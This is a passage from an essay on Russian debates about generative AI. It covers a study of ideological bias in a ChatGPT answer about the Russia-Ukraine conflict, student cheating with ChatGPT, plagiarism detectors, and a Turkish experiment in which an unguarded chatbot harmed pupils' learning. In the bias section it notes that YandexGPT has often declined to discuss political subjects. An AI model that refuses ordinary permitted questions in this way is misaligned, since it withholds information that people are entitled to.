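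This would probably not reassure Shnurenko much. Grigorenko worries about a business model and Medinsky about a profession. Even the 2016 doctrine treats foreign influence as the danger, whereas Shnurenko's Leviathan would be no better if it were Russian.

### One report on Ukraine

If Russians do use American models, they may take in American assumptions along with the answers. This is plausible because a model by default describes an event the way its training texts most often do, and for most models those texts are mainly English. The company then adjusts the model further to fit its own rules about acceptable answers.

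Olga Baysha and Vladislav Trofimov (2026) looked for such assumptions in *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* ("On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI"). They asked the free version of GPT-5, in English, to act as a political consultant and explain the origins of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including the roles of Russia and the West. They examined ChatGPT's 958-word answer sentence by sentence, looking at who appears as the cause of each event, which ideas appear together and what is missing.

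Some of Baysha and Trofimov's observations are sharp. In ChatGPT's account, Russia wanted to keep Ukraine in its orbit and use it as a buffer, whereas the West supported the protesters politically and talked to the opposition. ChatGPT presents Russia as pursuing its interests and the West as having only good intentions, although the European Union also had something to gain from its agreement with Kyiv. Baysha and Trofimov also noticed that the protests of 2013–2014 seem to happen without organisers in ChatGPT's text, which doesn't mention the protesters' use of weapons.

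Baysha and Trofimov conclude that ChatGPT produced a black-and-white story that reproduces a Western image of Russia. This is too strong, because they quote passages in which ChatGPT wrote that the removal of President Viktor Yanukovych did not follow all constitutional procedures, that people in the Donbas feared cultural marginalisation, and that Moscow saw Ukraine's cooperation with NATO as an existential threat. They also judge the text against a disputed version of events, in which the change of power was a coup and a false-flag operation. They object to the word "separatist" as a Western label, yet the leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk declared independence in the spring of 2014.

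Above all, they analysed a single text. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt might have produced a different answer, and asking in Russian might have changed it more. To show a bias in the model, they would have had to ask the same question many times in both languages, and also ask GigaChat, YandexGPT and a Chinese model. The comparison would be awkward for Russian developers too, since YandexGPT has often declined to discuss political subjects, and refusing to answer also shapes what people think.

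In one passage, Baysha and Trofimov come close to Shnurenko's view. They object that private companies decide, without any public mandate, which content is harmful to society, and they think this allows social engineering by whoever holds digital power. Their objection holds whether or not one accepts their reading of the Ukraine report. It applies equally to Sber and Yandex, though the Russian state has much closer ties to those two.

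### Ready-made answers

Russian educators now discuss Shnurenko's claim that such systems weaken thinking more than any other part of his theory, usually without using his vocabulary. The debate began in early 2023, when a graduate of the Russian State University for the Humanities announced online that he had written his thesis with ChatGPT. It had taken him 38 hours, and the plagiarism check rated the text 82 per cent original. The university proposed restricting access to ChatGPT in educational institutions. The minister of higher education, Valery Falkov, preferred to change the assignments. Anna Sibagatulina analysed Russian media coverage in *ChatGPT: Discussion in Russian Academia and Media* (2023) and found academics similarly divided between banning the program and teaching with it.

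Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky quote the student at length, and his account is less alarming than the headline. His degree was in state and municipal administration. He gave up on having ChatGPT write the plan and wrote it himself. He asked for the theoretical part one topic at a time, checked the references because some were fake, and rewrote muddled passages. The practical part was about the company where he worked, and he found that he knew more about it than ChatGPT could supply. But he also had ChatGPT rephrase part of another graduate's thesis, which is still plagiarism.

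Nobody would have known if he had kept quiet. Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky compare the affair with one from 2008, when a Russian journal accepted a nonsense article that a much simpler program had generated. Reviewers had stopped reading carefully long before chatbots existed. Universities have since tried to detect machine-written text with technical tools, and researchers at HSE University have built two detectors, one of them for text that a neural network has summarised or altered with synonyms. Dobryakova had predicted an endless "arms race" of this kind. She would rather remove the incentive to cheat by giving students work that they want to do themselves and know they can't learn to do without practice.

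Several Russian specialists repeated the worry in the autumn of 2026. Alexey Fyodorov, head of the Russian Quantum Center, compared AI to the answer books that Russian pupils use to copy their homework, as RT reported in *Глава РКЦ сравнил ИИ с ГДЗ* (2026) ("Head of the RQC Compared AI to Answer Books"). In another RT report from October, the education specialist Vlad Zavadsky said that ready answers can hinder a child's independent thinking if they replace the child's own attempts to solve the problem.

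An experiment in Turkey supports Zavadsky's condition. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a secondary school. In four mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic and the pupils then practised with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the solution. Afterwards everyone sat an exam without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent better. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had used only books and notes, while pupils who had been given hints did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

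The ordinary chatbot harmed learning because many pupils asked it for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, which is the finding closest to Shnurenko's hacked human, who welcomes the loss of control. But Bastani and colleagues measured only a few weeks of school mathematics. They did not test whether the pupils reasoned worse about anything else, whether the effect lasted, or whether the pupils became easier to steer, and his theory depends on all three. The group with hints is also a problem for his theory, since the same technology did no measurable damage once teachers had changed how it responded.

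Yury Chekhovich for years ran Antiplagiat, Russia's best-known plagiarism checker. In *Общество готовых ответов* ("A Society of Ready-Made Answers"), published in *Izvestia* in October 2026, he discusses how to turn AI into an amplifier of human intellect and an ally in education. Natalia Kopytova, the head of a school called Skolka, told RT in November that neural networks help pupils get past the fear of the blank page and look at a problem from a new angle, but can also make them less creative. The Turkish results only partly support Chekhovich's hope, because the hints prevented the damage but the pupils who had them learned no more than those with a textbook.
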